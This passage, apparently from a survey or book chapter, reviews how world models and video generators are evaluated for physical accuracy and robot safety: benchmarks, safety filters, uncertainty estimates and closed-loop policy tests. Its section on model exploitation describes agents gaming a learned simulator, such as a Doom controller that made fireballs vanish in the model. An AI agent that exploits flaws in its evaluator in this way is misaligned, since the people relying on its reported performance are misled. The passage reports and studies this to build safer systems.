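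Rädsch, Asano and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-IQ Verified*, audited the benchmark and found problems in 57.6% of its samples. About 35% of the text prompts were unclear or wrong. One described a brush as turning on a rotating platform, but the platform was still. In about 30% of the films, the scores depended partly on motion unrelated to the experiment, such as movement of the apparatus or chance events during filming that no model could predict.

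They corrected the prompts, removed the irrelevant motion and gave each experiment equal weight. The new score for an experiment is the average of four fractions, none of which can exceed 1:

$$\text{score} = \frac{q_1 + q_2 + q_3 + q_4}{4}, \qquad q_j = \min\Big\{1,\ \frac{O_j}{O_j^*}\Big\} \ \text{ for } j \le 3, \qquad q_4 = \min\Big\{1,\ \frac{E^*}{E}\Big\}$$

Here $O_1$, $O_2$ and $O_3$ are the three measures of motion and $E$ is the squared pixel error, all comparing the generated video with the first real take. The starred values compare the second real take with the first. If the two real takes overlap by 0.6 and the generated video overlaps the first take by 0.3, the model's score for that measure is half the full credit. If the model's squared pixel error is five times the error between the real takes, its score for pixel error is a fifth of the full credit.

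These changes altered the ranking of six newer models. Wan 2.2 fell from first to third and P-Video from fourth to last, while Sora 2 rose from last to fifth and Nvidia's Cosmos 3 from fifth to fourth. Better prompts helped every model except Wan 2.2, which also lost the most when Rädsch and colleagues removed the irrelevant motion. Part of its original lead was therefore unrelated to physics. They also found that Sora 2 performed notably worse in April 2026 than in October 2025, so an engineer who relies on a model hosted by another company would have to repeat the tests regularly.

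The new formula alone raised the scores of all six models in the audit, so comparing a score under it with the original best of 29.5 would not measure progress.

### Videos that look possible

A video can obey the laws of physics without showing what would actually happen. If the prompt is "a robot arm moves a full cup", a video in which the water spills and one in which it doesn't may both be plausible. *WorldModelBench* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2025) tests whether videos meet the weaker requirement of obeying the laws of physics. It has 350 prompts from seven areas, including driving and robotics, and people rate the videos without comparing them with a real outcome.

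Each video can earn up to ten points: three for following the instruction, two for visual quality and five for physics. The physics points cover five rules, including that objects don't pass through each other and that liquids flow naturally. The highest of the 14 original scores was 8.82, for Kling 1.5 from the Chinese company Kuaishou. Li and colleagues did not include a human baseline.

A model can score 8.82, which looks much better than 29.5 out of 100, and still make frequent errors. Only 61% of Kling's videos completed the task in the prompt. Its failure rates on the five physics rules were 7%, 12%, 4%, 11% and 7%. The share of videos with at least one violation is therefore between 12%, if the violations overlapped as much as possible, and 41%, if no video broke more than one rule. Even 12% is high for a model that has to check a rule like "do not spill". The 4% is for fluids, and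 it probably understates how often Kling gets liquids wrong, because a video without liquid cannot break that rule.

Li and colleagues also trained a small vision-language model to replace the human raters. On average its scores were within about 4% of theirs, but it gave 13 of the 14 models a higher score than people did. People rated the official version of Mochi 0.29 points higher than Runway, but the automatic rater scored it only 0.03 points higher. A developer using it to compare similar models could therefore reach the wrong conclusion.

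*PhyGround* (Lin, Akbari and colleagues, 2026) addresses some of these weaknesses by giving an expected physical outcome for each of its 250 prompts and reporting separate scores for 13 physical laws. Separate scores are useful to an engineer who needs accurate liquids but not accurate reflections. The human study was also designed to limit fatigue and bias among the raters.

### Predicting pixels and predicting embeddings

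Joint-embedding predictors such as Meta's V-JEPA generate no video, so researchers test them with a method borrowed from studies of infants, who look longer at events that violate their expectations. Researchers show the model two matching videos, one possible and one impossible. For example, a cup passes behind a box in both videos but comes out on the other side only in the possible one. At each step, the model predicts the embedding of the next frames, and researchers measure the distance between the prediction and the actual embedding. The model gets the pair right if this distance, or "surprise", is greater for the impossible video, so guessing gives 50% accuracy.

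Quentin Garrido and colleagues at Meta reported in 2025 that V-JEPA, trained on natural video, did well on such tests, while a model that predicted pixels scored closer to chance. This may be because a pixel predictor makes many small errors on textures and shadows, which can outweigh the error from a missing cup. V-JEPA predicts embeddings, which can leave those details out. But the models were separate systems, so other differences between them may also have contributed.

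This success with simple scenes did not carry over to the more complex simulated scenes in IntPhys 2, a harder benchmark that Meta released later in 2025. IntPhys 2 tests whether models recognise basic facts about objects, namely that they continue to exist, keep their properties, move along continuous paths and remain solid. Most of the models tested were near chance, while people were almost always right.

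These results do not contradict those of Kang and colleagues, because the tests measure different abilities. A model's surprise score can rise when a cup vanishes even if the model cannot predict where a cup will be in two seconds. A generator that moves a ball at the wrong speed may still keep it solid and in view. To find out whether predicting embeddings helps with unfamiliar speeds, researchers could train both kinds of model on the same balls with the same speeds missing, then use a probe to read the predicted speed from each.

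The two approaches can also work together. Rädsch and colleagues cite a project that uses Physics-IQ and employs V-JEPA 2 as a reward signal to improve the physics of generated videos. An engineer could also use a joint-embedding predictor to reject rollouts in which the cup vanishes or passes through the table. This would not catch a forecast in which the water stays in the cup when it would really spill, because both outcomes are physically possible.

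## Trials in which an agent acts on the model's predictions

In the physics tests, researchers chose the scenes and the model only had to predict them. An agent that acts on a model's predictions causes policy-induced shift, because it tends to choose actions that the model rates too highly, which researchers call model exploitation. Any search for the best predicted result also finds errors that make a result look good, so exploitation doesn't require any intent to deceive.

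The effect grows as the planner compares more candidates. Suppose every candidate movement has a true spill risk of 10%, and the model's estimates have independent random errors with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. A planner that compares ten candidates will typically pick one with an estimated risk of about 7%. With a thousand candidates, the chosen movement's estimated risk drops to about 3.5%, although its true risk is still 10%.

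### The Doom experiment

In an early example from 2018, Ha and Schmidhuber trained a Doom agent entirely on a world model's predictions. In the game, monsters at the far end of a room shoot fireballs, and the score is the number of time steps the player survives, up to 2,100. An average of 750 counts as solving the task. The model learned from 10,000 games played with random actions and predicted the next latent state and whether the player would die.

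Ha and Schmidhuber controlled the noise in the model with a setting called temperature. At a low temperature the model nearly always produces its most probable prediction, and at a high one its predictions vary more. They trained a controller at each temperature and tested it in the real game. The table gives means and standard deviations.

| Temperature | Steps survived in the model | Steps survived in the real game |
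|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 ± 140 | 193 ± 58 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 ± 277 | 196 ± 50 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 ± 690 | 868 ± 511 |
| 1.15 | 918 ± 546 | 1,092 ± 556 |
| 1.30 | 732 ± 269 | 753 ± 139 |

At the two lowest temperatures, the controller scored nearly perfectly in the model but did no better in the real game than random play, which averaged 210. The model's monsters rarely fired at these settings. In some rollouts, the controller also moved in ways that made fireballs disappear as they formed. Such errors were unusually easy for it to find because its inputs included the model's internal memory.

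Adding noise made these tricks unreliable, so the controller had to learn to dodge. Too much noise made the simulated game so hard that the controller learned less. Scores in the model fell steadily as the temperature rose, so Ha and Schmidhuber could identify 1.15 as the best setting only by playing the real game. This is harmless in Doom, but the same procedure with the robot arm would mean spilling water.

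### Short rollouts and penalties for uncertainty

MBPO, which Janner, Fu and colleagues described in *When to Trust Your Model* (2019), limits the exploitation of model errors by keeping rollouts short. Each rollout starts from a state the agent has visited in the real environment and lasts only a few steps, so the policy has little opportunity to reach states where the model is badly wrong. The agent also keeps collecting real data. If it exploits an error, the next real attempt fails and the model learns from the failure. On a simulated four-legged robot, MBPO needed 300,000 steps of experience to match the performance a leading model-free method reached in 3 million.

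This correction requires the agent to make the mistake at least once. An agent that learns only from a fixed set of recordings never gets the correction, so it needs some other reason to avoid actions that the model knows little about. Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, subtract a penalty from the predicted reward:

$$\tilde r(s,a) = \hat r(s,a) - \lambda\, u(s,a)$$

Here $u$ is an estimate of the model's uncertainty about what follows action $a$ in state $s$, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. If the penalty is always at least as large as the effect of the model's error, the penalised return is a lower bound on the real return. MOPO computes $u$ from the variance that a set of networks predicts, which doesn't guarantee that the penalty is large enough.

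A high enough reward can also outweigh the penalty. If a fast turn earns 1 point for saving time and the penalty is 0.6, the policy still makes the turn. That may be acceptable when the aim is a high average score, but a rule like "do not spill" needs a limit that applies however high the reward is.

### A constraint during training

SafeDreamer, which Huang, Ji and colleagues presented in 2024, treats safety as a constraint while the policy is learning. It extends Dreamer with a prediction of safety cost. The policy maximises predicted reward $\hat J_R$ subject to a limit $b$ on predicted cost $\hat J_C$:

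$$\max_\pi\, \min_{\lambda \ge 0}\ \hat J_R(\pi) - \lambda\big(\hat J_C(\pi) - b\big)$$

While the predicted cost is above the limit $b$, training raises $\lambda$, so each unit of cost counts for more. Once the cost is below the limit, $\lambda$ falls. Researchers don't have to guess the right penalty in advance, as they do with MOPO. Huang and colleagues report almost no safety cost on several tasks in Safety-Gymnasium, where simulated robots must reach goals while avoiding hazards.

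The limit applies to an average, so a policy can satisfy it and still occasionally spill what it is carrying. The world model also predicts the violations, so the policy can exploit errors in those predictions. SafeDreamer corrects the predictions with new experience, which includes breaking the rule in the simulator. This makes it better suited to training where violations do little harm than to a robot that has to be safe from its first movement.

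### Treating unfamiliar states as failures

Latent safety filters replace individual actions without changing the policy. The version by Nakamura and colleagues avoids failures that the model predicts, but *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) shows that the model can miss failures absent from its training data. Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy trained a world model on images of a simulated car, with no recordings of the car entering one of two danger zones. When a rollout steered the car into that zone, the model predicted that the car would jump to a safe place elsewhere on the map. A filter that relies on this prediction would let the car drive into the zone.

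The predicted state after the jump looks normal, so a detector that examines only predicted states will miss the problem. Seo and colleagues instead measure how uncertain the model is about each transition, meaning the combination of a latent state and an action. They train several small networks to predict the next latent state, five for the robot arm and ten for the car. The networks learn from the same recordings but start from different random weights, and their predictions are more likely to differ where there is little data.

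Each network $\hat f^k$ outputs a normal distribution, with a mean and a variance for every part of the latent state. The disagreement among $K$ networks is

$$u_{t+1} = D(z_t, a_t) = H\Big(\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \hat f^k\Big) - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} H\big(\hat f^k\big)$$

where $H$ is a form of entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is. The first term is the spread of all the predictions pooled together. The second is the average spread within each network's own prediction, which represents randomness in the environment. Subtracting it leaves the epistemic uncertainty.

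Suppose two networks predict how far the water will be below the rim after a turn. One predicts 10 millimetres and the other 4, both with a standard deviation of 2. The disagreement is 0.59, close to the maximum of 0.69 for two networks that are equally uncertain. If both have a standard deviation of 6, the same difference in means gives only 0.12, because networks that predict a noisy outcome can easily differ by 6 millimetres. If both predict 10 millimetres with the same standard deviation, however large, the disagreement is zero.

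Seo and colleagues turn this number into a decision by setting a threshold $\epsilon$, using conformal prediction on held-out recordings. For a real robot arm playing the block-stacking game Jenga, they took the 90th percentile of the disagreement within each of 30 recorded runs, sorted the 30 results and chose the 28th smallest as $\epsilon$. For a new run from the same distribution, there is then at least a 90% chance that no more than a tenth of the steps exceed the threshold.

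This guarantee limits false alarms on familiar data, but not the number of unfamiliar transitions that fall below the threshold, because nobody has recordings of them to calibrate with.

The filter then treats a transition above the threshold as a failure, with the combined safety margin

$$\tilde\ell(z,u) = \min\big\{\ell(z),\ \kappa(\epsilon - u)\big\}$$

Here $\ell$ is the classifier's safety score and $\kappa$ is a positive constant. If the score is 0.8, the threshold is 0.3, the disagreement is 0.5 and $\kappa$ is 1, the margin is $-0.2$, so the state counts as a failure even though the classifier scores it as safe. The reachability calculation, which finds the states from which failure is still avoidable, uses this margin in place of the original one. The filter can therefore intervene several steps before the arm would reach unfamiliar states, while it can still avoid them by passing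 through familiar ones. This safeguard is harder to offset with task reward than MOPO's penalty, because the calculation does not include reward.

An extended version of the filter stops the robot and asks for help if even the safest available action has a disagreement above the threshold. In Jenga, the arm kept working when the target block had a new colour that the model could handle, but halted when the scene looked very different from the training data.

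### Results on simulated and real robots

The first trials used the simulated car, for which Seo and colleagues could calculate exactly which states were safe. With only safe drives in the training data, the new filter correctly classified 93% of safe states and 95% of unsafe ones. A detector that looked only at the predicted latent state recognised 56% of unsafe states, as the example of the jumping car would suggest. Raising the threshold by 0.3 cut the share of unsafe states that the filter recognised from 95% to 43%.

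In another version, the car had to avoid an obstacle in the middle. Seo and colleagues added different numbers of random drives to 1,000 careful ones. The table shows balanced accuracy, which is the average of the accuracy on safe states and on unsafe states. The ordinary filter treats only known failures as unsafe.

| Random drives | 0 | 10 | 50 | 100 | 500 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
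| Ordinary filter | 0.50 | 0.79 | 0.84 | 0.75 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Uncertainty-aware filter | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.97 | 0.97 |

The advantage disappeared once the data included enough failures. With 50 random drives, the two filters also kept the car safe about equally often over all safe starting states, at 97% for the new filter and 98% for the ordinary one. But in 181 difficult cases where the car started pointing at the obstacle, the new filter kept it safe 82% of the time and the ordinary one 63%. In this version, the researchers gave the new filter some help by using the car's true position to switch off the uncertainty penalty outside the map.

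In a harder simulated task, a robot arm had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three without dropping the top one. The arm used either a policy trained by reinforcement learning or one trained to imitate successful runs. A more difficult version varied the size, weight and friction of the blocks. Failures and unfinished runs are given as percentages of all runs.

| Blocks and policy | Failures, no filter | Failures, ordinary filter | Failures, uncertainty-aware filter | Unfinished, no filter | Unfinished, uncertainty-aware filter |
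|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, reinforcement learning | 41 | 30 | 20 | 1 | 8 |
| Standard, imitation | 44 | 51 | 15 | 4 | 28 |
| Varied, reinforcement learning | 52 | 49 | 22 | 0 | 14 |
| Varied, imitation | 58 | 62 | 31 | 25 | 31 |

The imitation policy failed more often with the ordinary filter than with no filter. Seo and colleagues observed that this filter tended to detect danger late and then make abrupt, unsafe corrections. The imitation policy may also have contributed by taking the arm into states that the training data covered poorly, since the data for the standard blocks came from the reinforcement-learning policy. Engineers therefore can't assume that a filter tested with one policy will work with another.

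The uncertainty-aware filter reduced failures in all four cases and also raised the share of successful runs. But the arm still failed in 15% to 31% of runs, which is far too often for dangerous tasks.

Seo and colleagues also tested a policy trained with an image-based version of MOPO's uncertainty penalty. It failed in 63% of runs with the standard blocks and 95% with the varied ones. Adding the filter reduced these rates to 26% and 36%. This supports treating uncertainty as a limit rather than a penalty, although Seo and colleagues report only one penalty strength. The penalty still helped, since the policy learned nothing meaningful without it.

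On the physical arm, the task was to pull a block from a Jenga tower and place it on top. The training data contained 720 runs: 480 successes, 90 failures and 150 random movements that never touched the tower. Seo and colleagues replayed the actions from 50 runs in which the tower had collapsed, passing them through either an ordinary filter or the new one. They gave the ordinary filter a stricter setting to make the comparison fair. The tower fell in 82% of the runs with the ordinary filter and 8% with the new one.

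That is a large difference, and it comes from real contact between objects, which is hard to simulate. With four failures in 50 runs, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 17%, at 95% confidence. Every replayed run needed an intervention, so this test could not measure how often the filter would interrupt a good player. The arrangement of the tower also varied only slightly, and the researchers state that the model cannot reliably filter completely different arrangements.

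### Needless interventions and shared mistakes

With the standard blocks and the reinforcement-learning policy, the uncertainty-aware filter changed 38% of actions, compared with 7% for the ordinary filter. Some of these changes must have been useful, since failures fell. Others probably only slowed the arm down, since runs averaged 96 steps, compared with 61 without a filter.

Separating ignorance from randomness helps the filter change fewer actions and leave fewer runs unfinished. A version that did not separate them had slightly fewer failures, at 18%, but it changed 51% of actions and left 28% of runs unfinished. Whether fewer failures justify more unfinished runs depends on what happens when the agent stops. It is a nuisance if a robot stops with a cup in its gripper, but a car that stops on a motorway creates a new hazard.

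CQL and COMBO, two methods that don't use uncertainty estimates, did worse. They train the safety values to be lower for actions that are rare in the recordings. COMBO changed 55% of actions, but the arm failed as often as with no filter, so general caution did not make up for not identifying the dangerous actions.

The opposite error occurs when the networks in the ensemble agree on a wrong prediction. They all learn from the same recordings and have the same architecture, so they can easily learn the same false rule. For example, if the recordings show gentle movements, all five networks might learn the tilt rule described earlier and agree that a level cup is safe at any acceleration. The networks also share an encoder, so none of them can use information that it discards. Seo and colleagues acknowledge that predictions can be wrong even where the data are plentiful, and that a separate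 ensemble may not reflect the world model's own uncertainty.

Some hazards are missing from the encoder's input. In 2025, Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy studied a robot that had to keep a pot of wax from overheating. An ordinary camera cannot show temperature reliably, and filters trained only on its images could learn to avoid seeing a failure instead of preventing it. To address this, they trained the latent state with an additional sensor, which the robot did not need afterwards. Disagreement among networks would not have been enough to detect the hazard, because a hot pot and a cold one can look equally familiar.

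### Estimating the chance of staying safe

A filter gives only a yes-or-no decision, but a supervisor may want to know how likely a failure is. Mao, Umasudhan and Ruchkin (2025) estimate that probability from the latest camera images, for a controller they cannot change, in *How Safe Will I Be Given What I Saw?* They tested the method on a simulated racing car that had to stay on its track, a simulated cart balancing a pole, and a small physical vehicle called a Donkey Car that had to stay in its lane.

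Some of Mao and colleagues' predictors classify cases as safe or unsafe directly from images. Others use a world model to forecast what will happen and a separate evaluator to judge the forecast. They conclude that forecasting first works better over long horizons, but the advantage depends on the system and the design. In the racing game, the best forecasting predictor misclassified 36% of unsafe cases as safe at 180 frames ahead, compared with 54% for a direct predictor using a convolutional network. On the physical car at 90 frames, the two had the same overall accuracy score, and the corresponding rates were 42% and 43%, too high for either to serve as the only safeguard that far ahead.

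Probabilities of safety were easier to get right than verdicts of safe or unsafe. A predictor is calibrated if, among the cases to which it gives a 90% chance of safety, about 90% are safe. For the direct racing predictor at 180 frames, adjusting the outputs on held-out data reduced the average calibration error from 14 percentage points to less than 1. Conformal limits on the remaining error held slightly more often than the intended 95% in all three systems. The limits apply to the average of a group of similar predictions. If a group averages 90% and its limit is 9 points, the true share of safe cases should be between 81% and 99%, but any single forecast in the group could be much further off.

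Forecasting first also creates a distribution shift, because the evaluator learned from real images but has to judge predicted ones, which contain blur and other distortions. To test the effect, Mao and colleagues labelled 500 strongly distorted predictions by hand. The table shows the percentage of unsafe images that the evaluator classified as safe.

| System | Normal images | Distorted predictions | Distorted predictions, after adaptation |
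|---|---|---|---|
| Racing car | 0.4 | 52.8 | 7.1 |
| Cart and pole | 0.5 | 21.5 | 16.7 |
| Donkey Car | 2.7 | 18.3 | 9.2 |

An evaluator that is almost perfect on real images can therefore miss half the dangers in a forecast. The adaptation in the last column needs no labels. The program makes several altered copies of each new image by, for example, rotating it or changing its contrast. It then averages the evaluator's outputs over the copies and adjusts the evaluator slightly to make the average more definite. This had little effect on normal images, where the error rates were 0.6%, 1.3% and 3.2%.

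The method works if the evaluator already tends towards the correct answer, but it could also increase confidence in a wrong one. The test covers distorted pictures, not new tracks or new ways of driving. For those, Mao and colleagues rely on the conformal limits, which they expect to widen in unfamiliar situations. But the limits come from a fixed set of earlier data, with one limit for each range of predicted probabilities, so a 95% prediction for an unfamiliar bend gets the same narrow limit as a 95% prediction for a familiar one.

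### Learning what counts as safe from people

All the filters and predictors above need someone to label states as safe or unsafe. In *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models*, Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues (2026) collect this information by asking people to compare short clips and give a reason for their choice. The agent then plans with a reward model learned from the answers, so it doesn't need a hand-written reward or a separate safety rule.

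In one trial, researchers trained a world model on 600 recorded drives in a car-racing game. A person then drove inside the model for about five minutes, sometimes going onto the grass on purpose, which does no harm inside the model. A program cut these drives into clips and showed them to the person in pairs. The person said whether each clip was safe, and chose the better one only if both were.

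If $R_0$ and $R_1$ are the total rewards that the reward model gives the two clips, the predicted probability that the person prefers the first is

$$p = \frac{e^{R_0}}{e^{R_0} + e^{R_1}}$$

Training moves $p$ towards a label $\mu$. An ordinary preference for the first clip, perhaps because the car goes faster, gets a label of 0.75. For a single pair, the best fit is a difference in reward of $\ln 3$, or about 1.1. If the second clip is unsafe and the first is safe, the label is 1, and training keeps pushing the difference higher. Driving onto the grass therefore lowers the reward more than driving slowly does. With plain preferences, both kinds of answer get a label of 1, so the labels don't show that one matters more.

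The argument by Kazantzidis and colleagues shows that safety answers affect the reward model more strongly during training. They present it as a proof that justifications make a reward model prioritise safety, but it does not guarantee that the trained model ranks every safe drive above every unsafe one. A planner could still find a drive whose speed bonuses add up to more than the penalty for driving on the grass.

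In the trials, the car trained on preferences with justifications spent significantly less time on the grass than cars trained on plain preferences. It also earned a lower return than the version of plain preferences that allowed ties, because it slowed down for bends. Answering 500 questions took about 66 minutes with justifications and 62 without. These comparisons use ten drives by the best model for each method, so they don't show how much the result would vary with other people or after retraining. The paper's "real world" is the original game, which the world model imitates.

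Because the agent trained inside the world model, its training caused no new violations. A standard reinforcement-learning agent that learned in the game itself drove on the grass for about 50,000 steps. But the recordings used to train the world model included some unsafe driving.

Kazantzidis and colleagues then changed the track and the car after training. The car could still drive the course in reverse, and widening the road made little difference. On a narrower road, the car trained on plain preferences could not stay on the surface. The car trained on preferences with justifications tried to stay on it, even when it barely fitted, but sometimes stopped on very sharp bends. Making the car larger, which also changed how it handled, reduced performance slightly. Changing the colour of either the road or the grass did little harm, but changing both made the driving much worse.

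They suggest that the reward model learned to associate grey with road and green with grass, so that either colour alone was enough. This resembles Kang and colleagues' finding that video models match examples by colour first. The paper describes these tests in words only, without failure rates, so they are better evidence of which changes cause trouble than of how much trouble they cause.

In all these trials, the researchers who built the system also chose the tasks and most of the changes, so the failure rates depend on their choices and do not estimate how often a robot would fail in a kitchen. A stronger test would let someone else choose the changes after the developers had finalised the model and its thresholds. It would also have to include combinations of changes, since the racing car's dependence on colour became obvious only when two colours changed together.

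## Predictions compared with recorded robot executions

Researchers can test a world model against a recording of a real robot. They give the model the first camera image and the commands the robot received, then compare the video it generates with the recording. Because the starting scene and commands are the same, any difference in outcome is the model's error, apart from chance events. The test doesn't depend on a simulator, whose own physics may be wrong, and it can include failed attempts, which are the most important outcomes to recognise in a safety check.

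Duan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *WorldOracle*, used this design to test seven world models on 335 recorded episodes, almost ten hours in total.

### Replaying real actions, including failures

The episodes show two types of two-armed robot, the AgiBot G2 and the YAM, as well as human hands. The four tasks, which involve different physics, are picking up fruit, hanging towels on a rack, pouring coloured water between cups, and opening and closing drawers. In 275 of the episodes, a person steers the robot or does the task by hand. Each of these lasts about two minutes and contains several attempts, about 40% of which fail. In a failed attempt, the gripper may close on nothing, drop the towel or spill the water.

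A model trained mainly on successful demonstrations can learn that an object rises whenever a gripper closes near it, even if the object is not between the fingers. Duan and colleagues therefore included failures in the training data for the AgiBot robot too. About 20% of the attempts in those 1,779 episodes failed or were poorly executed. The test episodes add new fruits, containers, colours and lighting.

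In the other 60 episodes, the policy $\pi_{0.5}$ controlled the AgiBot robot. The robot's movements include hesitation, jitter and corrections, so they differ from those produced by a human operator. The policy worked in a closed loop, choosing each action after receiving new camera images. The benchmark then gives the recorded actions, unchanged, to the world model in an open loop. This tests whether the model predicts the results of given actions, but not whether the policy would choose the same actions if it received the model's video instead of real images.

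### What counts as a match

Duan and colleagues use four measures, each scored from 0 to 100. *Physical state correctness* measures whether each attempt ends the same way in the prediction as in reality. GPT-5.5, a language model that accepts images, writes criteria based on the last frame of the real attempt, such as "the banana is on the table". It then marks each one as met or not met in the predicted frame. The score is the share of criteria met, averaged over attempts and then over episodes.

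*Interaction spatial alignment* measures whether the arm and the object are in the right place throughout. A program matches visual features of each in the real and predicted frames, and finds the median distance $d$ between matches in pixels and a confidence $c$ in the matching. The score is

$$A = 100\, q_d\, q_c^3, \qquad q_d = \frac{150-d}{120}, \qquad q_c = \frac{c-0.5}{0.3}$$

with $q_d$ and $q_c$ limited to the range from 0 to 1. An object 60 pixels out of place, matched with a confidence of 0.74, gets $100 \times 0.75 \times 0.8^3$, or about 38. Cubing the confidence stops a doubtful match from earning a high score just because it happens to be close.

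*Key interaction area fidelity* compares the appearance of the arm and object within the regions they occupy in the real video, so the background does not affect this measure. The overall score is the average of these three measures. *Multi-view action coherence* repeats the alignment test for the arm in three camera views, and applies only to models that generate all three views.

### Accuracy over two minutes

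Five of the models predict robot movements. The table shows their scores on the AgiBot episodes with a human operator, for the first 30 seconds and for whole episodes.

| Model | Overall, 30 s | Overall, whole | Outcome, 30 s | Outcome, whole | Alignment, 30 s | Alignment, whole |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IRASim | 49.2 | 35.0 | 55.6 | 42.1 | 54.0 | 37.6 |
| Ctrl-World | 49.6 | 30.4 | 51.2 | 38.3 | 57.1 | 29.4 |
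| DreamDojo | 50.6 | 27.1 | 53.3 | 38.0 | 54.0 | 18.1 |
| Cosmos 3 | 54.0 | 26.6 | 53.1 | 33.4 | 67.4 | 25.3 |
| GE-Sim 2.0 | 73.9 | 63.3 | 72.5 | 60.3 | 81.4 | 73.5 |

Cosmos 3's score fell from 53.99 over the first 30 seconds to 26.60 over the whole episode, and GE-Sim 2.0's fell from 73.86 to 63.33. The whole-episode scores include the first 30 seconds, so scores for the later predictions alone would be lower. If every second counted equally, they would average about 17 for Cosmos 3 and about 60 for GE-Sim 2.0.

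Using a short test to choose a model for a long task can also lead to the wrong choice. Cosmos 3 came second over 30 seconds and last over whole episodes, while IRASim went from last to second. Some gaps between the weaker models are small enough to be due to chance, but Cosmos 3 was clearly ahead of IRASim over 30 seconds and clearly behind it over whole episodes.

Predicting for two minutes without a new observation is a harder test than a safety filter needs to pass, because a filter can restart its predictions from a new camera image at every step. But an evaluator that tests a policy on complete tasks inside the model has no real images to restart from.

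On the YAM robot, GE-Sim 2.0's score fell from 65.80 to 51.19 and Cosmos 3's from 59.16 to 37.83. The three models tested on human hands scored between 34 and 44 over 30 seconds and between 17 and 29 over whole episodes.

The episodes recorded from the policy last 23 seconds on average, so their scores are best compared with the 30-second scores. Four of the five models predicted outcomes less accurately for the policy than for human operators. GE-Sim 2.0 scored 57 for the policy and 73 for human operators, and Ctrl-World scored 27 and 51. This drop is consistent with policy-induced shift, but the policy episodes also leave out the drawer task, and with only 60 episodes, each score is uncertain by about seven points.

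### Following the arm without predicting the object

Over whole AgiBot episodes, GE-Sim 2.0 scored 97 for placing the arm correctly in all three camera views but only 60 for outcomes. Other models also scored higher for the arm than for the object. In the first 30 seconds, IRASim's alignment score was 78.8 for the arm and 29.1 for the object, and Cosmos 3's scores were 89.4 and 45.4. Duan and colleagues found this gap for every model, on both robots and on human hands.

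One likely reason is that the model is given the commands, which largely determine where the arm goes. GE-Sim 2.0 makes the arm's path easier to predict by drawing the commanded gripper positions onto each camera's image. The commands don't specify whether the fruit moves with the gripper, so the model has to predict that from the contact between them. In one drawer episode, a model scored 80.8 for alignment but 0 for the outcome, because its video left open a drawer that the real robot had closed.

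In another example, the real gripper misses a piece of fruit, but the generated video shows it picking the fruit up. This kind of error is dangerous for a rule check. Suppose the robot closes its gripper beside the cup and knocks it over, but the world model shows the gripper lifting the cup and placing it upright on the shelf. The classifier finds no spilt water in the predicted video, and both parts of the formula, "always not spilt" and "eventually on the shelf", are true. The check passes the behaviour, even though only the world model has made an error.

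Such errors can make a policy look much safer than it is. If 40 of 100 real grasps miss and half of the misses knock over the cup, the policy spills 20% of the time. If the model shows three in four misses as successes, regardless of whether the cup fell, only 5% of its rollouts contain a spill.

WorldOracle's scores combine successful and failed attempts, so they don't show how often a model predicts success for an attempt that failed, which a safety evaluator needs to know. Wang and colleagues, in their survey of robotics, describe MiraBench, which scores how well a model handles actions that should not succeed. They also recommend recording when each failure began, its likely cause and whether the robot recovered.

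### How far to trust the scores

The outcome score depends on GPT-5.5, which both writes the criteria and applies them. As a check, Duan and colleagues gave it the real frames from which it had written the criteria, and it marked every criterion as met, but a judge that always answered "met" would also pass this test. People also checked the criteria against the real frames.

A harder test used 40 events in which an attempt had changed something. Duan and colleagues replaced the final frame with the one from the end of the previous attempt, which should not meet the new criterion. The outcome score fell by 67.9% on average. A few criteria may already have been true in the earlier frame, but the remaining third of the score suggests that GPT-5.5 sometimes accepts an outcome that has not happened. It is instructed to reject only clear contradictions.

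For the cup, GPT-5.5 records a spill only if there is an obvious coloured puddle on the table, and ignores small drops. It also examines only the last frame of each attempt, whereas an "always" rule applies at every step. A world model that never predicted small spills could therefore get a perfect score for pouring.

The scores are more reliable for comparing models. In a study with 119 people and 128 pairs of predictions, people's preferences agreed with each of the four measures 88% to 93% of the time. But the comparison was not equal, because GE-Sim 2.0 had already trained on data from the AgiBot G1, which resembles the G2. Its overall lead at 30 seconds was about 20 points on the G2 but only about 7 on the YAM. For the YAM, the models trained on a public dataset with different scenes, and for human hands they had no additional training. Differences between the robots' scores therefore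 don't show which robot is harder to predict.

The people who ran the comparison also have a stake in it. Of the 16 authors, 15 list AgiBot or Nvidia as an affiliation. Nvidia makes Cosmos 3, and five of the Nvidia authors seem to have co-written the DreamDojo paper. Two of the AgiBot authors, Liliang Chen and Nan Wang, seem to have co-written the paper on GE-Sim 2.0, which won the comparison. This does not mean the results are wrong, and Nvidia's own Cosmos 3 did badly over whole episodes. The data and code are public, so an outside group could repeat the tests.

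### Running a policy inside a video model

In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025), Choromanski, Devin and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether a world model can replace real trials of a robot policy. They adapted the company's Veo 2 video model to predict four camera views of a two-armed robot from its planned movements. The policy uses the generated images to choose its next movements, and the model then generates new images from those movements. Because the test is closed-loop, errors in the video can change what the policy does next.

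The researchers compared eight versions of a Gemini Robotics policy on five tasks, such as putting grapes into a particular compartment of a box. They used 80 combinations of scene and instruction, and varied the instructions by rephrasing them, adding typos or changing the language. Each rollout lasted eight seconds, and people judged whether it succeeded. The study used more than 1,600 real trials, including the tests with unfamiliar scenes described below.

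In familiar conditions, the predicted success rates ranked the policies accurately and had a strong linear correlation with the real rates, but they were too low. The video model was particularly poor at simulating contact with small objects. In one rollout, a new object appeared while the gripper was handling another.

To simulate unfamiliar conditions, the researchers used an image-editing model to change the first frame and a second version of Veo to fill in the other camera views. They then built matching scenes with real objects. They added a coloured cloth, a small soft toy or a large one, or asked the robot to handle an object absent from the policies' training data. For the policy that had performed best in familiar conditions, the world model correctly predicted that extra toys would reduce performance the least, a new background more, and a new object the most.

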